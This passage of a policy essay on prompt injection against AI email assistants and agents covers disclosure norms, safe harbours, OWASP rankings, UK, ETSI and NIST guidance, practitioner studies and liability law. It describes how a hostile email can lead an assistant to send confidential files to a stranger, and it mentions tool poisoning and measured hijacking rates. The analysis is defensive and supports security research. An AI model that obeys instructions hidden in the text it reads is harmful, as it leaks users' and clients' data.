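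Nasr and colleagues admit that others could misuse their attack method, but they think withholding it would be more dangerous. Without public tools for testing, builders would deploy defences that only appear to work. A firm that wrongly trusts its filter has no reason to stop its assistant from sending email, and a determined attacker can find the filter's weakness by trial and error.

Researchers also disagree about how much detail to release. *ADVERSA* leaves out the exact prompts that worked and offers full materials to researchers on request. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* favours releasing attack code where appropriate, because criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are short of time. It asks researchers who withhold code to explain why.

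Damianakis and Psounis released far more, a collection of 444,498 attack instructions that anyone may reuse. It probably helps attackers little, because all the material comes from twenty datasets that were already public. Most of the instructions may not work either, since only about 2% of the distinct entries from two large competitions achieved their goal. But the collection marks which entries succeeded where the organisers had released that information, so an attacker can pick them out. The release is still defensible, because it gives defenders a much broader set of tests and attackers could already download the originals.

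Withholding the exact text makes more sense for a new email attack that can currently steal files from a named product. The software firm needs the wording to reproduce the attack, and the model provider can use it in training. Customers need to know only that the theft is possible and by what route, so they can restrict the assistant's access. The finder could publish those facts when the deadline expires and share the wording only with people working on defences. If she also kept the route secret, customers would be as uninformed as the users of the three coding agents on GitHub, whose vendors published no notice.

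Email providers could help settle the dispute by searching their traffic for published attack texts before and after each release. If copies of those texts made up a large share of real attacks soon after release, researchers would have a good reason to withhold more.

### Legal protection for finders

A researcher can test the email assistant fairly safely by opening her own account and sending herself hostile emails, but she may still break the terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms prohibit independent research on safety and trustworthiness, which exposes researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*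 that the implied threat of a ban discourages people from revealing flaws.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Stealing a test file through an injection resembles ordinary security testing, so it probably has a better claim to protection than a study of biased answers. The policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close her account.

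HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. Organisations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work. The protection is voluntary and covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. A software firm could therefore welcome tests of its assistant while its model provider closed the researcher's account for sending hostile text.

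Companies may be slow to adopt the AI version of HackerOne's safe harbour. They have been able to adopt the older version, which covers general security research, since 2022, but pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of 590 programmes (29%) had done so. This is a rough count of the programmes visible to one researcher's account, and it doesn't cover the AI version.

Companies that want private reports have good reason to offer this protection. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before revealing a flaw, but supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That request is fair if the company also promises not to punish researchers for what they find. Without that promise, they may prefer to stay silent or report anonymously, and only three of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous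 reports.

### Who should make defences usable

Many published defences are hard for a builder to adopt. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce rules outside the model. Two, Progent and FORGE, can be added to an existing agent without changing it, and a third, RTBAS, partly can. CaMeL, FIDES and the other two require a rebuilt agent or a different planning component. The comparison also lists each system's overhead, but it gives concrete figures only for CaMeL's extra tokens and lost tasks and for RTBAS, which loses about 2% of its usefulness.

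Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the problem of fitting such defences to existing agents is already solved, at least in prototype. That seems optimistic, since in their own experiment Progent roughly halved the share of office tasks completed. A small firm may also struggle to find out how a defence would affect its product. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for evaluating defences, notes that benchmarks for agents often require complicated set-ups.

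One answer is that researchers should close this gap. A team that presents its defence as practical should support that claim with working code, measurements of its overhead and a test on a realistic application. The team already understands the design, so it can do this work once and save thousands of firms from repeating it. Nasr and colleagues want researchers to release code so that others can attack the defence, and the same code would let builders try it out. Chang and colleagues want researchers to describe what a defence covers in the terms developers use for their own risks. A firm whose assistant reads emails from strangers and keeps a long-term memory could then look for defences against the risks that come with each feature.

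The other answer is that the companies earning money from these systems should do the work. Someone has to maintain research code as models and tools change, fix its faults and help the people who install it. Academic careers depend mainly on new results, and a doctoral student who wrote the code may leave within a few years. Model and platform providers have permanent engineering staff and can measure a defence's drawbacks on real traffic. They can also put a defence into software that thousands of builders already use.

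The fairest division gives researchers the tasks they can do most easily: releasing the code, measuring the defence's overhead and stating its limits. Companies should pay for maintenance and for building the defence into their products, because they collect the revenue and can reach the builders. Sometimes both duties fall on the same organisation. *The Devil is in the Context*, for example, was written mostly by researchers at Microsoft's Security Response Center. When a company's staff publish a defence that works, customers can fairly ask when the company's product will include it.

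## How security norms for AI applications are made, and whether developers follow them

Few people who build AI products read research papers about attacks. They are more likely to learn about prompt injection from a list of common risks, a government guide or a customer's security questionnaire. Documents like these create a norm, a shared idea of what a competent builder should do. The view that builders are responsible for security relies heavily on such norms because it assigns the work to thousands of firms that nobody supervises.

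### From a published attack to a standard

A security norm for AI applications usually starts with a published attack. Practitioners then add the flaw to a list of known vulnerabilities, governments write guidance about it, and a standards body turns the guidance into numbered requirements. Buyers can copy those requirements into contracts, and legislators can refer to them. Prompt injection went through most of these steps in just over three years.

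| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Goodside and Willison publicise the attack |
| August 2023 | OWASP puts it first on its new list for language-model applications |
| November 2023 | Agencies from 18 countries name it in their guidelines for secure AI |
| January 2025 | The UK government publishes a voluntary code of practice |
| April 2025 | ETSI, a European standards body, turns the code into a technical specification |
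| December 2025 | ETSI publishes a European Standard on the same subject |

The text became more precise along the way and gained more official standing. None of these steps created a penalty for ignoring it.

### The OWASP list from 2023 to 2026

OWASP has ranked the most serious risks to web applications since 2003. In 2023, Steve Wilson started a similar top ten for applications built on language models, and prompt injection has come first in all three editions. The list also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from eighth in 2023 to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the August 2026 edition, which is the change that matters most for the email assistant.

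In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads' central advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. A widely read list therefore supports the main duty in the builder view. According to ReversingLabs, Wilson says that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which a careful developer could largely avoid, and that this assumption proved false.

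Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the new emphasis. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", arguing that a system needs freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses. He expects companies to respond to the list by adding more approval steps, and he doubts that anyone can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates it afresh each time. But the software firm can block mail to strangers without predicting everything its assistant might do, and learning from failures is a poor substitute for that block when the first failure discloses the merger plans.

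OWASP (2026) reports that the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications had more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. Downloads measure interest, not whether developers follow the list, and even interested developers could miss the update. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that on 12 August OWASP's official landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

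A developer who finds the right edition may also need a second list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the language-model list covers a model used as a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools and remember earlier sessions, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP first published in December 2025, applies as well. The email assistant falls under both. OWASP has also taken over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing limits while an agent runs, and an appendix to the 2026 list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. A bank's compliance department will find that appendix useful, but a firm with three programmers may not know which of these documents to start with.

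People and companies with commercial interests in security are involved in this work. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind. OWASP's new sponsors include the security firms WitnessAI and Evoke Security. These ties are a reason to look closely at how OWASP decides which risks matter most, but they don't make its advice wrong. Much of the advice costs nothing to follow, since a builder can leave out a tool without buying anything.

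### How votes and incidents produced the ranking

OWASP based earlier editions entirely on the judgement of practitioners. In 2026, it checked that judgement against recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 1,075 (14%) were too vague to sort, which left 6,639.

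The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. According to Help Net Security, the project leads said that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the judgement of people who do the work. That is a reasonable precaution with new data, but it means the ranking mostly measures what practitioners worry about.

The votes and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone.

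The weights by themselves don't obviously explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings. Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second, so its average would be about 2. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, so its average would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

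and it would have lost first place. The same method works well for misinformation. If it was tenth in the vote and first in the incidents, its average would be 7.75, which fits its final position.

OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large lead in the vote counted for more than a narrow one. It may also have made an allowance for prompt injection because it thought the low incident count was misleading. Invicti says this belief is the main reason prompt injection kept its place. If so, the ranking depends partly on OWASP's explanation for the low count, and that explanation needs checking.

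### Why there are so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Teams fight prompt injection hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. The number of recorded incidents can be written as

R = A × q × r

where A is the number of attempted attacks, q is the share that succeed, and r is the share of successes that someone records and classifies as prompt injection. OWASP observes only R. The figures below are invented, but they show that very different situations can produce the same count.

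| Explanation | Attempts (A) | Share that succeed (q) | Share recorded (r) | Recorded incidents (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defence | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 50 |
| Poor recording | 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 50 |
| Attackers prefer other routes | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |

Some evidence supports the defence effect. Published filters stop many unsophisticated attacks, and the newest models resist most single attempts in their providers' tests. But if defence were the main explanation, there should have been an earlier period when defences were weak and incidents common, and Wilson doesn't describe one. He says the risks were purely theoretical when the first list appeared, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to use. OWASP could answer that the applications of 2023 had few tools worth hijacking. That is true, but it would mean that defence wasn't the reason for the low count at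 that time.

Sensitive information disclosure also poses a problem for OWASP's explanation. Practitioners ranked it second, so they presumably work hard to prevent it too, yet it appears in the incident record about as often as they expected. For the explanation to hold, defences against injection would have to be much better than defences against leaks, but research on adaptive attacks suggests that many injection defences are weak. Wilson himself says attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

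The evidence that flaws are poorly recorded is more direct. Three companies paid for reports about coding agents that leaked secrets, but none published a notice or assigned a CVE number, so a count based on the CVE catalogue would miss those flaws. OpenAI's reward programme rejects reports of attacks that work less than half the time. The employee in the email example may never learn that a message hijacked her assistant, so she may not report it.

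Classification probably lowers the count of prompt injection incidents further, because incident databases tend to describe what happened to the victim. If the record of the stolen file describes an assistant disclosing confidential data, a classifier could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure. If it describes an assistant sending mail it shouldn't have, the classifier could file it under excessive agency. Both categories ranked high in the incident data. The 1,075 unsorted records may include more cases, since someone writing a short report can easily miss a hidden instruction in an email.

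Attackers may also have little need for prompt injection yet. The criminals who robbed Snowflake's customers used stolen passwords, which work against many more companies than an attack on an AI assistant would. The scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found about 12,000 injections, or one for every 100,000 addresses. This suggests that attempts were still uncommon on the open web, though the scan didn't cover private email, where an attack on the assistant would arrive.

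Poor recording seems the best supported of these explanations, though defence and easier routes probably contribute. OWASP could separate them with more data. Model and platform providers could publish how many injection attempts they block, which would give a rough idea of A. People could also reread a random sample of incidents and sort them by how the attacker got in, to see how often the classifiers filed an injection under its consequences.

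OWASP may still be right to rank prompt injection first, because a ranking can reasonably reflect how bad a flaw could become as companies give agents more powers. But a low count doesn't prove that builders' defences work, as Invicti concludes it does. A firm that believed Invicti would have less reason to remove the send-mail tool.

### The UK code and its path to a European Standard

OWASP's list ranks risks but does not assign responsibility for them. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025 after DSIT's call for views, assigns duties by role. A "developer" creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a "system operator" deploys one in its own infrastructure. The code has 13 principles and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The following duties matter most for prompt injection.

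| Principle | Developer | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Secure design | Shall design the system to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, and limit its permissions on other systems to what it needs | The same duties |
| 3. Threats and risks | Shall tell operators about threats it can't resolve | Shall pass this information to end-users |
| 9. Testing | Shall test before release, and should share the findings with operators | Shall test before deployment, with the developer's support |
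| 11. Updates | Shall provide security updates where possible, and have a plan for when it can't | Shall deliver the updates to end-users |
| 12. Monitoring | Should help to monitor the system | Shall log the actions of the system and its users |

Principle 2 sets out the builder's main duty, and Principle 3 is a sensible way to handle a flaw that has no complete fix. In the email example, the software firm would have to tell the customer company that a stranger's message may still mislead the assistant, and the customer company would have to warn its staff.

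The roles are less clear higher up the supply chain. The model provider created the model and the software firm created the assistant, so both are developers. The code therefore doesn't settle whether "withstand attacks" means training the model, limiting its tools or both. It also requires developers to test but only recommends that they share the results. A model provider could therefore meet the testing requirement while withholding findings that the software firm needs to decide which tools are safe to connect.

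ETSI incorporated the code into its technical specification TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports that the specification has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track, across five phases from design to end of life. David C matched his advice on prompt injection to the specification, so it now shapes guidance that British security teams read.

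In December 2025, ETSI published EN 304 223 under the same title. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the 2023 guidelines and the UK code, and Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists indirect prompt injection among the risks the standard addresses. CADE explains that a European Standard goes through an extra stage, in which national standards organisations review and approve the text. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as setting minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain.

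The requirements in EN 304 223, which are worded with "shall", bind only an organisation that claims to follow the standard or has promised to in a contract. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition, lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard. For now, the standard is most useful to buyers. A customer company could write it into its contract with a software firm instead of drafting its own security terms.

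Developers' behaviour can already be checked roughly against Principle 6 of the UK code, which says that developers and operators shall publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods found no reporting channel at more than a third of the AI vendors they examined, and those vendors would have failed to meet this requirement. Many had no connection with the UK and may never have heard of the code, but a reporting address costs almost nothing, and the idea of having one is much older than the code.

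### NIST's work on agents

NIST has mostly worked on tests and control catalogues. In January 2025, its AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Staff used the AgentDojo benchmark and wrote new attacks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. When they repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If a norm only required developers to "test for prompt injection", they could test with the existing attacks and report the 11% rate.

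In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. This may have more influence than another list of risks, because US federal agencies have to choose their controls from that catalogue, and cloud companies that want to sell to them go through an assessment based on it. If NIST adds limits on an agent's tools to those controls, suppliers will have a commercial reason to adopt them without any new law.

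NIST's centre then asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, and named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. The following month, another part of NIST proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. That work is directly relevant to the assistant, which currently acts with all of the employee's authority.

### What studies of practitioners found

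Before language models became widespread, studies of machine learning found little sign that developers acted on published attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, and those at 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Some expected their machine learning provider to have dealt with the problem, an expectation the NSA later warned cloud customers about.

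Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed practitioners and found little awareness of security threats to machine learning systems. Their title, *"I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems"*, quotes one respondent. Better lists of vulnerabilities and better courses might reduce this ignorance, but it is not the whole problem.

Later work found other obstacles. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"*. The interviewees lacked training and couldn't judge how much risk their own systems faced, and their employers rewarded goals other than security. A developer in that position could agree with the OWASP list and still spend the week on a feature that a customer had asked for. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues,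 found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. This suggests that a low count of recorded incidents could discourage developers from adding defences.

These studies are small or rely on volunteers, and they mainly concern attacks such as altered images and poisoned data. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues tested deployed language-model products more directly, attacking 36 applications and succeeding against 31. The flaw had been public for less than a year, so the result is better evidence of how secure such applications were at first than of how developers behave now.

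*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployed agents in detail. It found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their work. These findings are more encouraging for the builder view, because many builders evidently do restrict what their agents do alone. But the builders' main worry was reliability. A step limit that keeps an agent on task may not protect against malicious instructions in a stranger's email, since an assistant following them can steal a file in two steps. Builders may also loosen the limits as models become more reliable at ordinary work, even if those models remain open to attack.

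Evidence from the products themselves is mixed. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, scanned 1,899 open-source servers that connect models to tools. They found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning, where a tool's description carries instructions for the model, in 5.5%. In July 2025, the security company Knostic searched the internet for exposed servers of this kind and found 1,862. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them showed their list of tools to a visitor who hadn't logged in. Knostic's sample overstates the problem because it looked only for exposed servers, while a code scanner finds only the flaws it was built to detect. Neither study measures how many developers limit what a model can do if a prompt injection succeeds.

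Larger companies don't necessarily disclose more about their testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documents for 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the documents for 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Some of these companies probably test privately, but their customers can't distinguish them from companies that don't test.

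I know of no representative survey of how many deployed assistants keep untrusted text away from powerful tools. The available studies show that some developers take precautions but many neglect basic ones. A policy that relied on developers alone would need far more of them to take those precautions.

### What reduced SQL injection

The history of SQL injection is a useful guide to what changes developers' behaviour. An article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* described the flaw in December 1998. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had dealt with the risk, and that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults and methods. He considers the flaw rare in websites today but gives no figures.

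Other evidence suggests the decline is less complete. In 2023, criminals exploited an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from many organisations. The 2025 edition of the CWE Top 25, a ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses, put SQL injection second. The ranking draws on the CVE catalogue, which covers widely installed products but generally leaves out websites that companies build for themselves. Both accounts can therefore be true if large sites have mostly fixed the flaw while small plug-ins and older products still contain it.

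Awareness alone was slow to reduce SQL injection. The flaw had been public for about twelve years when it peaked, and parameterised queries had been available that whole time. OWASP's list for web applications ranked injection first in 2010, 2013 and 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Developers could learn what to do from any of those lists, but only if they read them.

Contracts and penalties had some force, but their record is also poor. From 2004, the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, bound companies that handled card data and pointed them to OWASP's guidance. Heartland, a payment company that had passed an assessment against the standard, still lost data on about 130 million cards after an SQL injection in 2008. In 2016, the UK's data protection regulator fined the telecoms company TalkTalk £400,000 for a breach that also involved SQL injection. The fine came several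 years after SQL injection peaked, so it can't have started the decline, though it may have prompted slower companies to check their old web pages.

Safer tools fit the timing better. Web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails and Django, which appeared in 2004 and 2005, build parameterised or escaped queries for developers in normal use. PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, long included database functions with no support for parameterised queries. Its maintainers began warning against those functions in 2013 and removed them in 2015. Google went further with an internal library that accepts only queries written into the code, so a developer who tries to build a query from a visitor's text gets an error before the program runs.

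I think safer defaults were the main reason security improved, because they protect people who have never heard of the flaw. The history doesn't prove this, since awareness, contracts, fines and new frameworks overlapped, and no one ran a controlled experiment with the safer functions. Publicity about breaches may also have persuaded the maintainers to change their tools.

The lesson only partly applies to prompt injection, which has no equivalent of the parameterised query, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out in the ReversingLabs article. Agent software could still require approval by default before any irreversible action, or prevent a model from having access to both a stranger's email and a tool for sending mail. Users never notice a parameterised query, but these defaults would annoy them, so more developers would switch them off.

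### What would show that builders can be relied on

The invented example of 10,000 builders assumed that every builder would spend $2,000 on controls if the job fell to builders. Suppose only a share *a* of them does, and that each builder faces the same risk. The total cost in millions of dollars is then

20*a* + 200(1 − 0.8*a*) = 200 − 140*a*

The total cost is $60 million, as before, if every builder takes precautions, and $130 million if half do. A model fix that removed half of all losses would bring the total cost to $110 million with no help from builders, so relying on builders alone would be cheaper only if more than about 64% of them took precautions. The real threshold will differ, but supporting the builder view requires evidence of how many builders take precautions, as well as how effective those precautions are.

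The most direct evidence would come from testing a random sample of the AI assistants that companies can buy. The testers would set up their own accounts, send hostile emails, adapt them after each failure and record whether they managed to steal a file. If they tested 300 randomly chosen assistants and couldn't steal a file from any, they could be about 95% confident that the same tests would succeed against fewer than 1% of all such assistants. They would have to choose the products themselves, because firms that volunteer are likely to be more careful than the rest.

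A good result on a security test could still be due to the model rather than the software built around it. To test that software separately, a firm could replace the model with a short program that always tries to send a confidential file to a stranger, then check whether the software blocks the attempt. This simulates a completely compromised model, and the tester doesn't need to know how to write attacks. A customer could ask for the result before buying, and a purchasing standard could require it.

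Repeating the survey each year would show whether norms change what builders do. If the share of assistants that passed rose after a new OWASP list or a change in contract terms, builders would seem to be responding to those. If it jumped only after a platform provider changed its default settings, the platform's change would explain the improvement. The researchers should also report results for small and large builders separately. If the large firms passed and most of the small ones failed, it would be reasonable to let large firms design their own controls and expect platform providers to supply controls for everyone else.

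## Where law and contracts place the loss

Law and contracts decide who pays for a stolen file, though surveys and standards can show what a careful builder does. Suppose the file holds merger plans belonging to a client of the customer company, and the leak costs the client $5 million. The stranger owes that money, but victims rarely find such people. The client will seek the money from the customer company, which promised to keep the plans confidential. The company will try to recover it from the software firm, and the firm from its model provider. How much each of them can recover depends largely on their contracts.

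### What the provider's contract leaves to the firm

In its Services Agreement (May 2025 version), OpenAI promises to follow a published set of security measures and to supply services that match their documentation. Otherwise it provides the services "as is" and doesn't guarantee that it will correct defects. The promise about documentation gives customers little protection against prompt injection. OpenAI already warns in its guidance for builders that attackers can still trick agents, so a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is arguably behaving as documented.

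The agreement defines "Input" as the text that a customer or its users send to the model, and "Output" as the text that the model returns. The customer, here the software firm, is responsible for all Input and for every use of the Output. The stranger's email probably counts as the firm's Input because it reaches the model through the firm's application. The model's call to the send-mail tool is Output. The firm has accepted responsibility for both, even though it didn't write the email or want the call.

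OpenAI's total liability can't exceed what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. Neither side pays for indirect losses such as lost profits, with a few exceptions. If OpenAI breaks its promise about security measures, the customer can claim indirect losses, but the twelve-month cap still applies. Only gross negligence or wilful misconduct removes both limits.

Other providers use similar terms. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, quotes a twelve-month liability cap from Cohere, an exclusion of indirect losses from Anthropic, and terms for Gemini models that limit Google's liability to what the customer paid over twelve months.

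With invented figures, suppose the customer company pays the software firm $40,000 a year, the firm pays its model provider $300,000 a year, and both contracts have a twelve-month cap. Even if each buyer proves that its supplier broke the contract, the $5 million ends up like this:

| Party | Loss it faces | Most it can recover | Loss it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer company | $5,000,000 | $40,000 | $4,960,000 |
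| Software firm | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Model provider | $40,000 | Nothing | $40,000 |

The customer company keeps 99.2% of the loss, although it neither trained the model nor wrote the software.

The result is very different if the client sues the model provider directly. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, meaning cover its costs and any damages, when an outsider brings a claim related to the customer's application or content. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm could owe the whole $5 million plus OpenAI's legal fees. OpenAI's main indemnity to the customer covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property, so it wouldn't cover the theft. A small firm would probably become insolvent, and the provider might then have to pay.

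This arrangement also applies to companies that use OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf and for supervising the agents appropriately. A customer could object that an agent following an attacker's instructions isn't acting on the customer's behalf, though the agent is using access that the customer gave it.

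The terms are harsher for a firm that offers its mail service as an app inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (December 2025) limit OpenAI's liability to $100. The developer must indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from anything the app returns, presumably including a stranger's email. OpenAI promises "reasonable and appropriate" measures to secure its services, but the cap means it would owe little for breaking that promise.

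There is a fair argument for liability caps. A model provider that earns $300,000 from a firm can't know whether the firm's customers keep recipes or merger plans in their files, so it can't set a price that reflects the risk. Without a cap, it might charge everyone more or refuse risky customers. But unless the provider was grossly negligent, the same cap applies whether it trained its model well or carelessly, so the cap weakens its financial reason to do better.

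A signed order form overrides OpenAI's standard agreement, so large buyers can negotiate, but the software firm probably can't. The agreement sends most claims to private arbitration, so even if the firm disputes the result and wins, there might be no public ruling for other firms to use.

### What EU law adds

Some legal duties apply whatever the parties agree. Several EU laws bear on the email assistant, but most let regulators impose fines and don't give the victim a claim.

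| EU law | When it applies | Whom it mainly affects in the example | Claim for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Whoever markets a high-risk system | None |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Since 2 August 2025 | Model provider | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Software firm | None |
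| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Software firm, possibly the model provider | Individuals only |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since 25 May 2018 | Customer company and its suppliers | People whose personal data leaked |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter the systems' behaviour or output. It lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", though it doesn't name prompt injection. The protection has to be appropriate to the risk, so it doesn't have to be perfect. A 2026 amendment postponed the duty to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

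An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk, but a system that scores job applicants is. Under Article 25, a customer company that starts using the email assistant to rank CVs changes the product's intended purpose and may become the system's "provider", the Act's term for whoever answers for a system on the market. It would then have to meet Article 15. The software firm would have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. A sentence in the firm's terms could be enough to rule them out, and the customer would then have to comply without a right to that help.

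Article 25 also requires anyone who markets a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access needed to comply. A firm that builds a recruitment tool could use this to request a model's injection test results, but the firm with the email assistant has no such right.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act places a weaker duty on providers of general-purpose models, who must give builders documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to obey instructions in email is surely a limitation, but the required minimum contents don't include the results of attack tests. Article 55 adds adversarial testing for the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must document these tests for the EU's AI Office,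 not for builders. Article 55 also requires cybersecurity for the model itself, mainly against threats such as theft.

None of these articles provides for compensating the client. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. Depending on national law, a court may still treat a breach of the AI Act as evidence of fault.

### A flaw that nobody can fully fix

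The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU, including remote processing that the product needs and its manufacturer designs. It would normally cover an assistant that customers install in their mail program, but perhaps not one that runs only as a website. The software firm would count as the manufacturer.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will allow manufacturers to sell products only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". Prompt injection is publicly known and fits both definitions, so the Act, read literally, would ban the sale of nearly every assistant that reads outside text.

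A narrower reading is more plausible, because the definition refers to a weakness in the product, and a model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions is a weakness in one part of it. If the surrounding software can't send files out while the assistant handles a stranger's email, the attacker has no practical way to steal them. The assistant in the running example does give him a way, and its maker has every reason to know this, so the product would break the rule. The firm couldn't defend itself by pointing out that nobody can fix the model, since it could have removed the send-mail tool.

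This reading doesn't solve the problem of false summaries, which no available control fully prevents. The Act ties its security requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a regulator could accept a product whose remaining risk is small and well documented. But the Act contains no express exception for flaws that have no fix. The ban doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

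Manufacturers must also supply their products with secure default settings. This rule could affect Microsoft's Agent Framework, which leaves its approval step off by default. A manufacturer that breaks the main security duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The firm must exercise due diligence when it uses components from other suppliers. The Act's introduction suggests checks such as searching public vulnerability databases for known flaws. That search would reveal little about prompt injection, because vendors often pay for reports of injection flaws without publishing a CVE entry. The introduction also suggests further testing, which would be more useful. A model that the firm downloads and includes in its product more clearly counts as a "component" than one it reaches over the internet.

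The reporting duties already apply. If the firm learns that someone has used an injection to steal a file through its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so the firm can't wait for a complete fix before filing it. It must also tell affected users. These reports could improve the poor documentation of injection incidents, though a firm can only report attacks it notices.

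### When the victim is an individual

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes some property and data used wholly or partly for work, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own.

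The client's $5 million claim fails under the directive because the client is a company, the plans are business data, and the stranger copied them without destroying anything. The directive would help someone at home whose assistant deleted her family photographs after reading a hostile email. She could claim against the assistant's manufacturer, and also against the model provider if the model was a component whose defect made the whole product defective.

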